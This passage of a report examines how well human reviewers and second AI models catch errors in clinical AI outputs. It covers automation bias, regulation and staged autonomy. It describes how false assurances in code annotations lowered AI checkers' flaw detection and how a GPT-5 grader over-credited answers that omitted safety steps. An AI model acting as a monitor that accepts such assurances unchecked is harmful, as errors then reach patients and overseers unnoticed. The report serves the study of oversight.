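These detection rates are invented, but the lower two are plausible. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers recognised 49% of incorrect assertions when their only task was to judge them.

A more accurate model can result in more uncaught errors if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 3% to 1%, but reviewers who used to catch 90% of errors now catch 35%. The number of uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs then rises from 3 to 6.5.

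Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row reasonably expects the next one to be correct, so she needs stronger evidence to doubt it. Her doubts also turn out to be wrong more often. Suppose she questions 65% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. At an error rate of 3%, she questions about 68 of every 1,000 outputs, and about 20 of those are wrong. At 0.5%, she questions about 53, and only about three are wrong. A reviewer whose doubts are unfounded 15 times out of 16 will probably start to let doubtful cases pass, and some of those will be errors.

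A hospital can measure how often reviewers catch errors in AI outputs instead of assuming that they do. It could plant known errors in a small share of outputs and use software to reveal each one before anybody acts on it. This would also mean that reviewers encounter errors a little more often.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

A hospital with too few human reviewers may use a second AI model to check the first one's output. This can catch mistakes, but the second model may be biased toward accepting that output, much as people are.

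In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this on computer code. They gave models pairs of functions, one with a known security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and asked whether each was safe. The code came with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered 916 pairs and 11 model versions from four companies.

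False assurances lowered models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because models often searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. A false assurance is harder to refute because the model has to notice that a line of code is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, readers of step-by-step reasoning also had difficulty noticing omissions.

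The remedies had mixed results. Telling models to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first but failed on new functions. When the assurances were false, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points after it checked each note against the code in a separate step and was shown which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. In a small preliminary test, turning the notes into a checklist made results worse because the model called more functions safe after working through the list.

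The study used isolated functions and fabricated notes, so its figures don't apply to medicine. But Feier and colleagues, who work for the medical AI company John Snow Labs, describe a similar weakness in a medical setting. They used GPT-5 to mark other models' answers and had clinicians review about 10% of them. GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to answers about emergencies such as chest pain when a sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step. They don't report how often this happened.

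Two models may also make the same mistake because they learned from much the same text. A second model that sees the first one's answer may adopt it, as GPT-4 often repeated physicians' diagnoses in Everett and colleagues' trial. A physician who sees that a second AI has checked the answer may also check it less carefully herself. In the example with 30 errors, a physician who catches 65% misses 10.5. If a second model first removes 40% of the errors and she still catches 65% of the rest, she misses only 6.3. If she checks less carefully and catches only 35% of the rest, she misses 11.7, slightly more than with no second model.

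A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence. For example, a hospital could give a second model the question and the record without the first model's answer, or compare that answer with the result from its approved calculator.

### Watching the system in use

Some errors arise only after a tool is approved, such as when a laboratory changes its units, the hospital adopts new diagnosis codes, or physicians begin to use the tool for patients it was never tested on. Rerunning the original tests on a schedule will catch changes in the program or the model. Detecting changes in the data requires watching for other signs, such as a query that suddenly returns no patients.

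Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose many measures, including the time reviewers spend on each case and the share of outputs they change. This share is easy to record but hard to interpret. A low share could mean that the outputs are good or that reviewers aren't reading them. A high share doesn't prove that the tool is bad, since the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial rejected a good deal of sound advice.

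It would be more informative to have clinicians answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the AI's answers. Even this is slow to reveal a problem. At an error rate of 3%, a sample of 100 outputs a month would contain about three errors, and six in one month could easily be due to chance.

Evidence about patient outcomes is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US regulator had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials registered outside the US database, but it would have had to miss a large number to change this conclusion.

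### What the rules ask of people

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's final but non-binding guidance, explains how the agency currently interprets that law. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. One is that its purpose must include letting professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

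To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also identify its inputs and flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency reasons that urgency increases automation bias, and cites a single conference paper from 2004 to support this.

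One of the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, resembles the example of the physician's 4.2%. A program that gives one answer instead of a list of options would normally be regulated as a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. If the program predicted events in the next 24 hours, it would still be regulated as a device because it would fail the criterion on independent review, as officials explained in a public briefing, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

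The criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, and developers don't have to show that physicians catch wrong recommendations. The guidance mentions only that some developers may need to run usability tests. This matters because CORA's physicians could review the passages behind each answer and still often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Displaying the stroke formula and its dated inputs might work better, but none of the trials described here tested that.

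The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, including language models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach.

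The current text of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

None of this applies yet, because an amendment postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, a group that included medical devices in the original Act.

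Developers can easily make people aware of automation bias, but awareness does little to prevent it. Skitka's students and the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had reason to expect errors, but both groups still made mistakes when the advice was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should aim only for awareness when system design and working conditions also cause the bias.

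The World Health Organization cannot bind hospitals, but many governments follow its advice. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models (language models that also handle images and other data) warns of automation bias and recommends independent audits after release for models in wide use. Audits seem more achievable than human control of medical decisions, because auditors can take more time than a physician has between patients.

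Lawyers have a comparable professional rule in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which advises that they must verify a generative AI tool's output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers can look up a case, but some have been fined for invented citations, which shows that being able to check doesn't ensure that people do.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, EU rules require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Checking separately helps catch more errors. If each person misses 35% of false matches and they judge independently, both will miss about 12% of them, but if the second person simply agrees with the first, both will miss 35%.

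### The dispute over human oversight

Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight they call for. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable, because a person is supposedly watching, and shift blame for failures from the agencies and companies that chose the tool to the employee who used it. Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their oversight plan works, before they adopt it. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher in Germany, similarly complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

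The objection applies well to hospitals. Suppose a hospital justifies buying an assistant with a 3% error rate by having a physician approve every answer, then gives her 15 seconds for each one. If a patient is harmed, the record will show that she approved the answer but not how little time she had. American provider groups seem to have this problem in mind. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

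Adding a human reviewer can also make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when that was the AI, and to do better when it was the person. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved a modern language model, but more recent medical trials show the same pattern. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, for example, GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who could use it.

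This is a serious argument against having a person approve everything, but a weaker one for removing the person. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but a hospital would accept some loss of accuracy to avoid a few fatal mistakes. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI also had the same information, whereas a physician may know things that aren't in the record, such as a recent bleed the patient mentioned on the way in. Patients also have an interest in having someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, which software can't do.

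Much of the disagreement eases if each party is responsible for the errors it can catch. The developer and the hospital can check a formula against its publication, and it makes little sense to blame a physician for a wrong constant in code she can't read. But the developer can't know that the physician's colleague withdrew a patient's diagnosis last week. It is fair to expect the physician to catch that, provided the screen shows which diagnoses went into the score and she has time to look.

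### Giving a system more authority in stages

Instead of deciding once whether to trust a system, a hospital could let it do more as evidence accumulates. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three levels:

1. The system watches and raises alerts but changes nothing. It might compare the result of the approved stroke calculator with the record and point out a diagnosis that looks out of date.
2. It makes recommendations, and a person reviews them all.
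3. It acts directly in a few clearly defined situations, still under supervision.

In their scheme, fixed rules handle whatever they can, and cheaper models pass doubtful cases to stronger models before any reach a person. They also recommend concentrating human checks on findings where an error would do the most harm.

Reviewing only the riskiest outputs, with more time for each, could catch more errors than reviewing everything quickly. Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that hurried reviewers catch 35% of the errors, or about 10. If the hospital could pick out 200 risky outputs that contained 20 of the errors, and reviewers with more time caught 90% of those, they would catch 18. The benefit depends on how well the hospital can identify risky outputs. If the 200 contained only six of the errors, as a random selection would on average, the reviewers would catch about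 five.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a clinic. Zabolotnii and colleagues also set no thresholds for moving a system up a level, and the obvious measure, the rate of errors physicians catch, understates how often the system is wrong. If physicians at the second level catch 35% of errors, a system that is wrong 3% of the time will appear wrong only about 1% of the time. The less carefully they check, the sooner the system will seem ready to act without them. To avoid this, the hospital would have to base promotion on a sample of cases that clinicians had answered without seeing the AI's output.
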